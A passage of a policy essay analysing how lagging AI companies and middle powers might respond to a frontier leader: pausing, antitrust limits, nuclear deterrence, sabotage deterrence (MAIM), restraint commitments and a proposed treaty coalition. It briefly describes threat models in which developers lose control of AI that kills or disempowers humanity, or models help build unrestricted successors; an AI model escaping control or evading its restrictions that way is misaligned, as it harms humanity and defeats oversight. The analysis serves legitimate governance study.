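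A small calculation shows how the first conditions interact. Suppose the follower values its own victory at 1, the leader's at 0.6 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both race and 15 percent if the follower's pause leads the leader to slow down. If *p* is the follower's chance of winning a race that ends safely, then:

Value of racing = 0.8 × (*p* + 0.6 × (1 − *p*))

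Value of pausing = 0.85 × 0.6 = 0.51

Pausing is better for the follower if its chance of winning, *p*, is below about 9 percent. If the leader doesn't slow down, the value of pausing falls to 0.48, and racing is better however small that chance is.

The main objection to followers pausing so that the leader can slow down is that most followers cannot affect the leader's pace by themselves. Suppose the nearest three followers are three, five and nine months behind. The leader can stop for three months without being caught. If only the second follower pauses, the leader still has three months. It has five if only the first pauses, and nine if both do. Chinese laboratories have been four to seven months behind, so even if every American follower stopped, the leader could not wait much longer than that without losing its lead to China.

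One proponent of pausing from behind has since mostly given up the argument. AI may improve too abruptly for a lead of a few months to be used this way, and a short pause may not be nearly long enough to learn how to make such a system safe.

A laboratory that paused could still use its standing to press for rules that bind everyone. Its engineers would understand the technology, and nobody could easily accuse it of trying to slow its rivals in order to overtake them. Gomez already argues that "a small group of companies in Silicon Valley" should not be in charge of AI safety (Winnipeg Free Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026)). But he is also raising billions to train better models, so listeners may suspect that he wants to weaken his competitors too. A paused laboratory would be more convincing at first, but its influence would fade as its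 models aged and its staff left.

Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*, describe why leading AI companies find it hard to stop. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". His account suggests that a company can recognise the danger and still conclude it must continue because a competitor will. A pause by Cohere would not change that reasoning, since Cohere is not the competitor Anthropic fears.

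### What competition law allows

Laboratories might do better by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. The American Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The examples of prohibited agreements in Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union include those that limit technical development.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million under that article. They and Daimler, which escaped a fine by reporting the cartel, had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission found that restricting technical progress in this way was illegal even though the companies had not fixed prices. A pact not to train more capable models would also restrict technical progress, although its purpose would be to protect the public.

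Good intentions may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 an American association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. EU law is somewhat more flexible. It permits restrictive agreements if their benefits outweigh the harm, consumers get a fair share of those benefits, and the restrictions are indispensable. The laboratories would have to prove that their agreement met these conditions, and could be fined up to a tenth of their worldwide turnover if they misjudged it.

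Companies behind the frontier can pool their research with less legal risk than the leaders can. The EU automatically exempts many research agreements between competitors from its ban on anticompetitive agreements if their combined market share is no more than 25 percent. Mistral and Cohere might qualify, but OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not. American courts weigh a research venture's benefits against its harm to competition, and partners that notify the government in advance face smaller damages if they lose an antitrust suit.

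A laboratory can also legally pause on its own, and competitors can lobby together for a law requiring all of them to pause. A public offer to stop if a rival stops is legally riskier, because regulators could treat it as an invitation to collude. OpenAI's promise would raise similar problems, since it would require a detailed agreement between two of the largest companies in the market. The safest way for laboratories to slow down together is under a government order.

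### Companies can be bought

The leader can buy a company that threatens it. At the valuations above, Anthropic could buy all of Cohere with less than 3 percent of its own shares. Regulators might block the purchase, and Canada and Germany could make it difficult, but Anthropic could still hire Cohere's best researchers one by one.

A company also has no army to deter an attack and no export controls to bargain with. Cohere, for example, will not design its own chips. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to it, only governments could retaliate, by withholding chipmaking machines or memory chips. A company's own government can also give it orders, as happened to Anthropic in June.

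A lagging company's owners have less to lose than a country's citizens do. An investor with shares in both Cohere and Anthropic might welcome one buying the other, but a Canadian hospital that had chosen Cohere to avoid depending on an American company would end up depending on one anyway. That is a good reason for Ottawa to insist that Cohere's headquarters stay in Canada.

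## Deterring a leader by nuclear forces and threats of sabotage

Some lagging states, unlike lagging companies, can punish a leader that threatens them. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten to destroy the leader's cities if the leader attacks. A state with capable spies, hackers or missiles can threaten to wreck the leader's AI project before the leader finishes it. If either threat works, the state can be safe without catching up.

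### Whether nuclear retaliation would still work

A second-strike force consists of nuclear weapons that could survive a surprise attack and then hit the attacker. Submarines are the best-known example. They are hard to destroy because they are hard to find, as are launchers that move around on lorries. To retaliate, the country must also still be able to order a launch after the attack and get some warheads past the enemy's missile defences.

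*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that advanced AI could weaken each part of this system. Submarines leave faint traces, such as noise, that are hard to distinguish from the background. An AI that combined readings from many sensors might detect these traces, and it might track mobile launchers similarly. It could also help confuse the opponent's command system and improve missile defence.

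Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, are more concerned with the pace of invention than with any particular weapon. A state that alone had superhuman AI scientists and engineers could keep fielding new weapons before its rivals had answered the last ones. On this view, the fact that nobody can yet describe a reliable way to disarm a nuclear power is no reassurance, because the AI would be searching for one.

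The best counterarguments start from how complete a disarming attack would have to be. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a state can keep its nuclear command system physically separate from other networks, which makes a disabling cyberattack much harder. He also considers swarms of tiny drones that block missile launchers with small explosions, but expects such methods to miss some weapons, potentially leaving dozens of warheads that the victim would probably fire.

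A leader would find it hard to prevent all nuclear retaliation. Suppose a follower has 300 warheads. If the leader destroys 90 percent of them before launch and shoots down 90 percent of the rest, three will still hit it. To have nearly a 90 percent chance that none arrives, it must stop each warhead with 98 percent probability at each stage. This calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others. In reality their fates are linked, which could help either side. A single undetected submarine may carry many warheads, while one successful attack on the command system could stop every launch.

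Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a slight lead would probably not be enough, because a very advanced AI might dominate opponents who have today's models but not those whose models are only a little worse than the leader's. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and slow progress in robotics may limit how fast a leader can build them. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks people in the AI industry exaggerate how much the technology will change deterrence.

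The follower can also use AI to hide its nuclear forces. A RAND report by Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) lists hiding versus finding among four military contests that AI could reshape. A follower a few months behind could plan submarine patrols or design decoys with a model nearly as good as the one the leader uses to find those forces.

If the follower is only months behind, the case that its nuclear forces would survive seems stronger. New sensors and interceptors take time to build and are hard to conceal, which gives the follower some time to respond. The leader also can't rehearse a disarming attack, so it would be risking its cities on a method never tried in full. An attack on the follower's command system is a greater worry, because it might need little new hardware and give no warning. If the leader were years ahead in both AI and manufacturing, nobody could be confident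 that the follower's forces would survive.

A follower that loses confidence in its nuclear force may become more dangerous. It could decide to fire as soon as its sensors report incoming missiles, instead of waiting for them to land. That protects its weapons against a surprise attack, but a faulty sensor could then start a nuclear war.

Even a secure nuclear force protects a state against only some dangers. Delaney counts China as nearly powerless if its government falls or if it stops being a great power. A nuclear threat can help prevent an invasion, but China could stop being a great power without being attacked, because the American economy had grown many times larger. A threat of nuclear war over economic growth would hardly be credible. Most middle powers have no nuclear weapons and so depend on an ally's, and for many of them that ally is the technological leader.

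### Threatening the AI project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose another kind of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state bids for dominance through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Because every state expects this, none should try. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. But under MAIM, rivals act before the dangerous system exists, while nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

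The rivals would start by spying on the project to learn what it is doing. They could then secretly sabotage it, openly launch cyberattacks on it, and eventually strike the data centres with conventional weapons. If none of that worked, they could threaten things unrelated to AI, and the conflict would become an ordinary confrontation between great powers. The early steps show the leader how seriously its rivals take the matter and give it a chance to stop.

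MAIM somewhat resembles the preventive war that Truman rejected in 1950, but it targets one project and would leave the rival state intact. *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage one another's projects whatever anyone advises, and recommends that governments make the resulting standoff more orderly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that a threat of sabotage may be the default. It says a state may sabotage a rival's project because it fears what the rival would do with a powerful AI, or because it fears the rival will lose control of it. The second fear could give a follower reason to stop even a leader whose intentions it trusted.

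For threats of sabotage to keep anyone safe, the follower must be able to see how far the leader has got and reach what it wants to disable. Both sides also need a shared understanding of what would trigger an attack, and a way to stop the fighting from spreading.

### Seeing how far the leader has got

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that satellite counts of data centres and customs records of chip purchases may be poor guides to AI progress, because a new algorithm can matter as much as a new data centre. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years. Arnold also worries that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly conclude that it was close to superintelligence,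 and recommend an attack.

He adds that development is spread over many laboratories and sites, and that a breakthrough might come too quickly for spies to report it. Spying could also make things worse, since an agent who learns how far a rival has got may also steal its methods, and the rival can't easily tell monitoring from theft.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want rivals to agree on inspections, and think the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to allow them. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect, and so can't use that threat to obtain the inspections it needs to detect it. The state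 could threaten something else, such as targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be a more general and riskier kind of blackmail.

The problem is less circular than MIRI suggests, because American AI projects are not well hidden to begin with. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to be at security level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, where level 5 can keep out the best-resourced states. China can probably learn a good deal about American projects without permission. The United States may find it harder to see inside Chinese laboratories, though Chinese companies publish many of their models.

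Followers could find it harder to see what the leader is doing as the stakes rise. Even Britain has already lost its early look at one of Anthropic's models. Followers could make up some of the loss by sharing intelligence, which would cost much less than building a joint laboratory and should also reduce the chance that one misread clue leads to an attack.

### Reaching the data centres

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier projects are easy to disrupt. The projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to bury easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that the leader would otherwise spend on research.

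Iran showed in 2026 that military attacks can reach commercial data centres. During its war with the United States, which began that February, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes these as the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure.

These attacks show that a regional power can hit data centres, at least when they are just across the Gulf. They do not show that sabotage can stop a frontier project, because the sites served many kinds of customer and nobody has shown that a leading model depended on them. They also do not show that a state would attack data centres in peacetime to prevent superintelligence, since the two countries were already at war. Attacking the American mainland would be far harder for most followers and much more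 likely to bring massive retaliation.

Middle powers that host the leader's data centres to gain leverage also give the leader's enemies a reason to attack them.

MIRI doubts that sabotage could do more than delay an AI project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI's analyst had seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but did not stop. He admits that this is a small sample, and such exercises mostly reflect what the players and designers already believe.

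The value of a delay depends on how the follower uses it. Suppose a follower is six months behind and keeps developing AI at full speed while sabotage halves the leader's speed. The follower gains half a month every month and catches up after a year. If sabotage slows the leader by only 11 percent, catching up takes about four and a half years. If the leader retaliates and slows the follower equally, the follower never catches up. Sabotage therefore works best for a state that is also trying to match the leader. A state with no serious AI programme, such as Russia, can only postpone the danger, unless it uses the time to get an agreement.

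Sabotage may also become harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips will keep reducing the hardware needed for a given level of AI, and that developers are learning to spread training over several sites. Eventually a dangerous project might not need a large data centre. They conclude that this kind of deterrence would be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja don't claim much more, since they want MAIM to hold for some years, until states can replace it with a system they can verify.

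### Where the threshold lies

To be deterred, a leader has to know which step would provoke a response. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. Thousands of AIs designing their own successors would be clearly different from engineers using AI to write code.

MIRI thinks this line is too close to the disaster. If the recursion took weeks, rivals might discover it too late to act. A leader could also approach the line gradually, by giving its models slightly more of the research each month so that no single step seemed worth a war. And a developer can't be sure in advance what a new model will be able to do, so a company trying to build a better programming assistant may build an automated researcher by accident.

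Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that vague threats can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack might bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the similar example of NATO, which has not specified what a Russian aircraft must do before someone shoots it down. Russia would probably still intrude more often if it knew that nobody would fire.

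These examples support vague thresholds only up to a point, because being unable to tell whether the offence has happened is a much bigger problem than ambiguity about the punishment. Everyone would notice if the American grid failed, and radar can follow an aircraft. But the share of research done by machines changes inside a company, where it is harder for outsiders to see, and even the company's managers may disagree about how to measure it.

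The two governments must also believe roughly the same things about AI. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If Chinese leaders share that scepticism, they won't make threats early enough to deter an American recursion. If American leaders think China is sceptical, they may ignore a serious Chinese threat.

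MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the gathering of large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals could then see violations more easily and would have longer to respond. But states would have to give up much of the AI they want for medicine and industry as well as the systems they fear. A leader is unlikely to accept that unless its rivals do too, which would make the arrangement arms control rather than deterrence.

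### Keeping the conflict small

The leader must also believe that racing will leave it worse off than holding back. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that the leader loses its project whether it obeys the threat or is sabotaged, so it may as well race.

Suppose dominance is worth 100 to the leader, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops it nine times out of ten. The other outcomes are worth zero.

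Value of racing = 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5

Value of holding back = 0

Without a penalty for failure, racing has an expected value of 5, so the leader races despite a 90% chance of failing. If a failed attempt also brings a penalty worth 10, the expected value falls to 5 − 0.9 × 10 = −4, and the leader holds back. The penalty could be military, or a group of states could impose it through trade. But it may have to be very large to deter someone who hopes to dominate the world.

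Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would stop a project whenever they saw it as an imminent threat. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, however, the plan's proponents wanted Washington to make clear that a rival's destabilising project "will provoke retaliation". They may have meant only sabotage. If they meant something broader, the threat is stronger, but the risk of war is also greater.

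The two reply to Rehman and colleagues that the threat would hurt even a determined leader. It would have to spend money guarding its project, and it would reveal its intentions if it refused inspections and continued after small attacks. Rivals could then justify stronger measures. Their argument makes sense if both sides read the signals correctly, but the leader might see the first cyberattacks as the start of a war and hit back before losing anything else.

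Milder forms of sabotage may also stop working before harsher ones do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states to guard important projects more carefully, possibly with the help of AI that finds and fixes security flaws. A follower that could no longer hack a project would have only missiles left. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. The original plan would also put data centres in remote places, where a strike would kill fewer people. Delaney mentions that a government that preferred MAIM to a race might deliberately choose less than the highest level of cybersecurity.

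Leaving its laboratories open to sabotage is a lot to ask of a leader, because a laboratory that China can enter may also be open to criminals, and a thief who copies the model gains much more than a saboteur. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead recommend making the AI industry so resilient that an attack would gain too little to be tempting. This suits the United States better than its rivals, because a follower that relied on sabotage would lose its defence. Such a follower might attack before the industry became resilient.

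The risk of a mistaken attack also rises with the number of states making the threat. If five followers each have an independent 5 percent chance of attacking by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23 percent. Followers that want to deter a leader this way would do better to share what they know and agree on who decides whether to attack than to prepare separate attacks.

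Delaney estimates that there is about a 25 percent chance that fear of sabotage, or sabotage itself, will hold American AI back by at least six months. He gets this by multiplying three guesses:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70 percent.
- China then carries out attacks that delay American development by six months or more: 60 percent.
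- The United States then backs down rather than risk a world war: 60 percent.

The estimate leaves out the plan's preferred outcome, in which the threat alone persuades the United States not to race and China never attacks. On the other hand, a six-month delay is a modest success, since it would roughly cancel China's present lag but would not protect anyone for long.

China and Russia could conceivably threaten sabotage. Allies of the United States that sabotaged its AI project would be attacking the country that defends them, and news of such a plan could harm them more than the leader's AI would. The allies may still benefit if Chinese threats slow the American project, but they would have no say in when China attacked, and some of the targets might be on their soil.

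### How a leader could promise restraint

A rival has less reason to attack a leader it does not fear. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They argue that restraint serves American interests, because a war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won. They also note that during the Cold War the United States sometimes chose stabilising nuclear forces over ones better suited to winning a war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers mutual restraint and reassurance to threats of preventive war.

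An aggressive leader would make the same promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it was strong enough. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 by breaking its promise. Giving up 30 today as a goodwill gesture doesn't show that a leader is peaceful, because an aggressive one would accept that loss to avoid an early war, and the loss is the same whether or not it later keeps its word. A penalty of 30 that applies only if the leader breaks its promise reduces the gain from doing so to 70, but the penalty has to reach 100 before it changes the decision.

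Ordinary penalties probably won't reach that level. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, and foreign governments may have little leverage over a country that has outgrown them. A sum that seems enormous now could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. Governments also change, so a rival can't learn much about the next president from a sincere promise by the current one.

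Patell and Guest therefore look for collateral that would keep its value. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Middle powers also hope to gain leverage from data centres, but here the leader would grant it deliberately. The United States would have to leave enough of its computing power abroad for the loss to be serious, and keep replacing old chips with new ones. A leader able to disarm a nuclear power might also be able to take the chips back by force, although it would have to attack two countries at once.

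A more ambitious approach is to make the attack impossible. Patell and Guest consider having the United States offer an AI that refuses to help attack other countries, which Davidson wants middle powers to demand. But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a foreign government would have to be sure that there was no secret model without the restriction. Even a model that refused to plan an invasion might invent a material or engine that the armed forces then used in one. It might also help build a successor that did not refuse. Forcing every later model to keep the rule could make harmful rules permanent too.

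Weapons could have built-in limits too. One that could fire only after an enemy attack would be useless for a surprise strike, but both sides would try to feed it false evidence about whether an attack had happened. A missile that disabled itself on entering a certain country's airspace would be simpler to check, because it would only need to detect its own location. The rival would still have to trust that the United States was not building other missiles without the limit.

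Some smaller measures need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the published documents that set out how its models should behave, and Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. The wording would need care, because an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and last only a few hours. One earlier bill might not have covered such a strike, since it applied to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, or that the president expected to last that long.

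Patell and Guest concede that such measures probably wouldn't reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it. But no rival is certain, so each has to estimate the chances that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, and that Washington would then use it to destroy the rival's independence. If a rival puts the first two at 80 percent each and the third at 50 percent, multiplying them gives a 32 percent chance of disaster. If the disaster would be five times as bad as a preventive war, and the war would be sure to prevent it, the rival should attack whenever the chance is above 20 percent. Measures that cut its estimate of American hostility from 50 to 30 percent would lower the chance of disaster to about 19 percent, just low enough to keep the peace.

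Partial reassurance can therefore matter, though this result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. The reassurance also has to last only until the lagging power catches up. If China expected to catch up within a year, it would need to trust the United States only for that year.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust rivals not to use superintelligence against them, and that American assurances would not reassure Russia. They are probably right about spoken assurances, but they don't discuss chips held abroad or changes to American law, which a rival could check. Washington has also made its promises harder to believe by cutting off its own allies from Fable 5 without warning.

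This kind of restraint might help the weakest followers least. Patell and Guest want the United States to reassure states that could start a preventive war, mostly China and Russia. Canada or Indonesia could not start one, so Washington has no comparable reason to offer them anything. A model trained to respect every country's sovereignty would protect them too, but chips held as collateral for China's safety would not.

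## A treaty coalition of middle powers

A middle power that can neither catch up with the leader nor deter it alone might still join others to stop the race. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens, writing for the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, proposed a treaty whose members would try to prevent anyone, including the United States and China, from building superintelligence. They built the proposal on their earlier forecast of how an unrestrained race would end.

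### How the race could end

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) considers a future in which AI systems do most of the research on better AI. The country with the best system would then improve it fastest, so the authors think its lead could only grow until it became overwhelming military power. Unless the superpowers agree to stop, they expect one of three outcomes:

- One superpower gains permanent dominance over everyone else.
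- A superpower that is about to lose attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.
- The developers lose control of their AI, which kills or permanently disempowers humanity.

If progress is predictable, or the leader hides its work badly, the losing power will realise that it has one last chance to act and may attack. A well-hidden programme makes war less likely only because the losing power finds out too late. Inspections without an agreed limit on development could therefore be dangerous, because they would show a rival when to strike.

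The forecast depends heavily on assuming that a lead can only grow. China's lag has so far shown no clear trend, although AI does not yet do most of the research. Two superpowers might also reach superintelligence so close together that neither could dominate the other. The forecast is less certain if AI stops improving before it can automate research. Even then, it includes the risks that weaker AI could undermine nuclear deterrence and spread propaganda on a huge scale, and that middle powers would lose diplomatic leverage as foreign companies automated their economies.

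### The Vassal's Wager

The "Vassal's Wager" means allying with one superpower in the hope that it wins. Chatham House describes a milder version, in which a state commits to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs.

An ally that bets on a patron comes through safely only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a great-power war and then respects the ally's sovereignty. If the chances of these were 60, 80, 80 and 70 percent, each assuming that the earlier conditions hold, the ally would have a 27 percent chance of coming through safely.

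The last condition remains a concern even if everything else goes well. An ally that the United States mistreats today can close American bases or withhold chipmaking machines. A patron with superintelligence would need neither the bases nor the machines, so the ally would have no way to enforce any promise.

Staying neutral would not protect a middle power much, since it could still suffer from a war or an uncontrolled AI. A middle power probably could not stop the race alone either. A supplier such as the Netherlands could delay the superpowers by withholding exports, but they would probably build their own supply chains in a handful of years. Nuclear-armed middle powers could threaten war, but they would struggle to define exactly what would trigger it, and they could not carry out the threat in small steps.

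### What the treaty would do

The treaty's members would accept inspections and limits on AI research. For the details, Amadori and colleagues point to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That draft would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips to check compliance, but it depends on the United States and China to lead. Amadori and colleagues ask how other states could bring those two countries in.

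The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 percent of world GDP and 20 percent of world population. Until then, a government could sign without having to impose penalties on anyone. This would protect the first signatories from having to confront a superpower almost alone.

After activation, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. If a state continued dangerous research outside the inspection system, members would tighten the export controls, then add targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as an imminent armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

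Members would take each step together, at thresholds published in advance, so that outsiders would know what to expect and no single member would face all the retaliation. The hope is that isolation would become more damaging as membership grew. Eventually one superpower might join to put pressure on the other, which would then have to follow.

### Who could reach both thresholds

In 2025, 20 percent of world output is about $23 trillion, and 20 percent of world population is about 1.6 billion people. The table uses market exchange rates and leaves out the United States and China.

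| Group | Share of world GDP (%) | Share of world population (%) | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Canada and Australia | 22 | 6 | No |
| The same, with Britain, Japan and South Korea | 30 | 9 | No |
| The same, with Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Nigeria and Turkey | 37 | 21 | Yes |
| EU and India | 22 | 23 | Yes |
| India, Japan, Britain, Canada, Brazil, South Korea, Mexico, Australia, Turkey and Indonesia | 22 | 30 | Yes |

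Rich countries easily meet the GDP threshold but have too few people, so they need India or several large developing countries, whose governments may care more about getting AI cheaply than about stopping it. India has also refused for decades to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory.

The EU and India could barely activate the treaty by themselves. If Germany, France or Italy stayed out, the rest would fall below 20 percent of world GDP. EU sanctions also need the agreement of all 27 governments, so any one of them could block a step that the treaty was supposed to make automatic.

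The thresholds measure size, which is a poor guide to how much pressure a coalition could apply. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan could do the most to stop new AI data centres from opening, yet together they have about 7 percent of world GDP and less than 3 percent of the world's population. A coalition of the EU and India would include only one of the four, the Netherlands.

### Free riders and defectors

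If the treaty stopped superintelligence, a country that had stayed out would be as safe as the members that had paid for it. The coalition's trade restrictions on outsiders are meant to remove this incentive to stay out. Suppose joining would cost a country 3 in lost trade with the United States, and its membership would improve the treaty's chances by an amount it values at 1. It would stay out unless the restrictions cost it more than 2.

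That is plausible for a coalition with half the world economy. A coalition with a fifth of it would have less to offer than the United States, which produces about a quarter of the world's output. So the treaty would be weakest just after it took effect, when it most needed new members. Countries outside the treaty could also offer jobs to AI researchers who wanted to keep working. Few people can advance the most capable systems, so even a few departures would matter.

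The United States could also pressure one member at a time. Tariffs that cost $100 billion a year would take 0.4 percent of the income of a $25 trillion coalition, but more than 4 percent of Canada's if they all fell on Canada. Acting together would not prevent this, because the United States would still choose whom to punish. The other members would have to compensate Canada for years.

When a reader raised the danger of defection, a co-author conceded that the first version of the proposal had not dealt with it. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, though these would also make governments more reluctant to join. His main argument was that leaders would be hard to buy off if they believed that even the best outcome of the race would end their country's independence. Few governments seem to believe that now, and a new government could reverse its predecessor's view.

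### Giving up American AI

Import restrictions would hurt the members first. British hospitals and companies that lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June would have to give up the American AI services the treaty covered for as long as the United States stayed outside it. Members also buy most of their AI chips from American companies, and the US government could ban those sales. In contrast, Tom Davidson's strategy for Forethought starts by securing access to American AI.

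Members could reduce the disruption by restricting only new and more dangerous models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also tries to preserve current, safe uses of AI. But an American company that kept its existing customers in Europe and India would lose less by staying outside the treaty, which would weaken the pressure on Washington.

The authors' forecast suggests that an embargo on supplies would work for only a few years, so they want governments to act early. Once a superpower believes it can build superintelligence soon, it may accept enormous losses for a chance at total victory. One author, replying to readers, agreed that this worry was reasonable. He thought economic measures might still slow the superpowers and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which he said had "a good chance of being effective".

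### Self-defence and the danger of war

The claim to self-defence is the hardest part of the treaty to justify in law. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments accept that a state may also act against an attack that is about to happen. A training run in Texas would not ordinarily count as either. The members could agree to treat it as an attack, but a treaty does not bind states that have not joined, so the United States could still call a strike on its data centres an act of aggression.

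Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate defence. They expect norms to change as governments recognise the danger. They are replying to Rehman and colleagues, who called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". A treaty with dozens of members would still be coercive, though not unilateral.

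Trade law is a smaller obstacle. World Trade Organization rules allow restrictions that protect essential security interests, though governments dispute how far this exception goes. The United States relies on the exception to defend its own chip controls, which would weaken any complaint it made about others doing the same.

The proposal's precedents for restricting trade are the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, both of which had American support from the start. A closer comparison is the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which states without such weapons negotiated over the objections of the states that had them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, which shows that disapproval by many smaller states is not enough. That treaty imposes no trade penalties, however, so it does not show what an embargo could achieve.

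The treaty could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Its members would claim a right to use force, which is what its proponents fear a losing superpower will do. They argue that clear thresholds and gradual penalties would give a superpower many chances to stop before anyone used force. That would help if members could tell when a state had crossed a threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats verification, and whether states would tolerate the monitoring it requires, as a key issue for any ban. A coalition without the United States or China would have no right to inspect the laboratories that worried it most.

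Relying on one shared assessment would make separate mistaken attacks less likely, but a single false alarm could commit all the members at once.

### Is the treaty in its members' interest?

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praised the plan's honest account of how much pressure it would take to restrain the superpowers, but objected that it had no way out once begun and that any member that defected would gain a great deal. He thought overstretched governments would refuse to use their scarce leverage on a global mission, and Americans would resent foreigners trying to regulate American companies without the consent of American voters. In his view, AI safety advocates should help middle powers defend themselves against misuse of AI and the loss of jobs and tax revenue.

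His complaint that there is no way out is only partly fair. Signing commits a government to little before activation, and the penalties rise in steps. The complaint is more convincing after activation, because a coalition that backed down then would have lost money and angered a superpower for nothing.

The authors would reply that preventing superintelligence is itself in the national interest if the alternative is losing one's independence. Take the earlier figure of 27 percent for a loyal ally, and suppose that a failed treaty would leave a member with a 15 percent chance of coming through safely. If success would make it completely safe, joining is better when the treaty's chance of success, *q*, satisfies:

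*q* + 0.15 × (1 − *q*) > 0.27

This is true if *q* is above about 14 percent. Someone who doubts that any superpower will gain such overwhelming power might put the chances at 70 percent for a loyal ally and 50 percent after a failed treaty. For that person, the treaty would need a 40 percent chance of success. Even 14 percent looks optimistic while no government has publicly offered to join. The threshold would fall, though, if governments came to trust their patrons less.

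Leicht thinks that if middle powers do badly enough, frightened countries in the chip supply chain might try to halt AI development, even though this would ruin their own economies. He wants to avert this danger by making those countries stronger, while the treaty proposal would organise the same pressure before they become desperate.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a much more modest initiative. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asked companies to accept mandatory testing before releasing a model, and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. It asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that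 could set standards, help with verification and bring states together when AI reached certain capabilities.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya, and the foreign ministers of Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan's president also signed. Two months earlier, his country had helped found the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to CADE's *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

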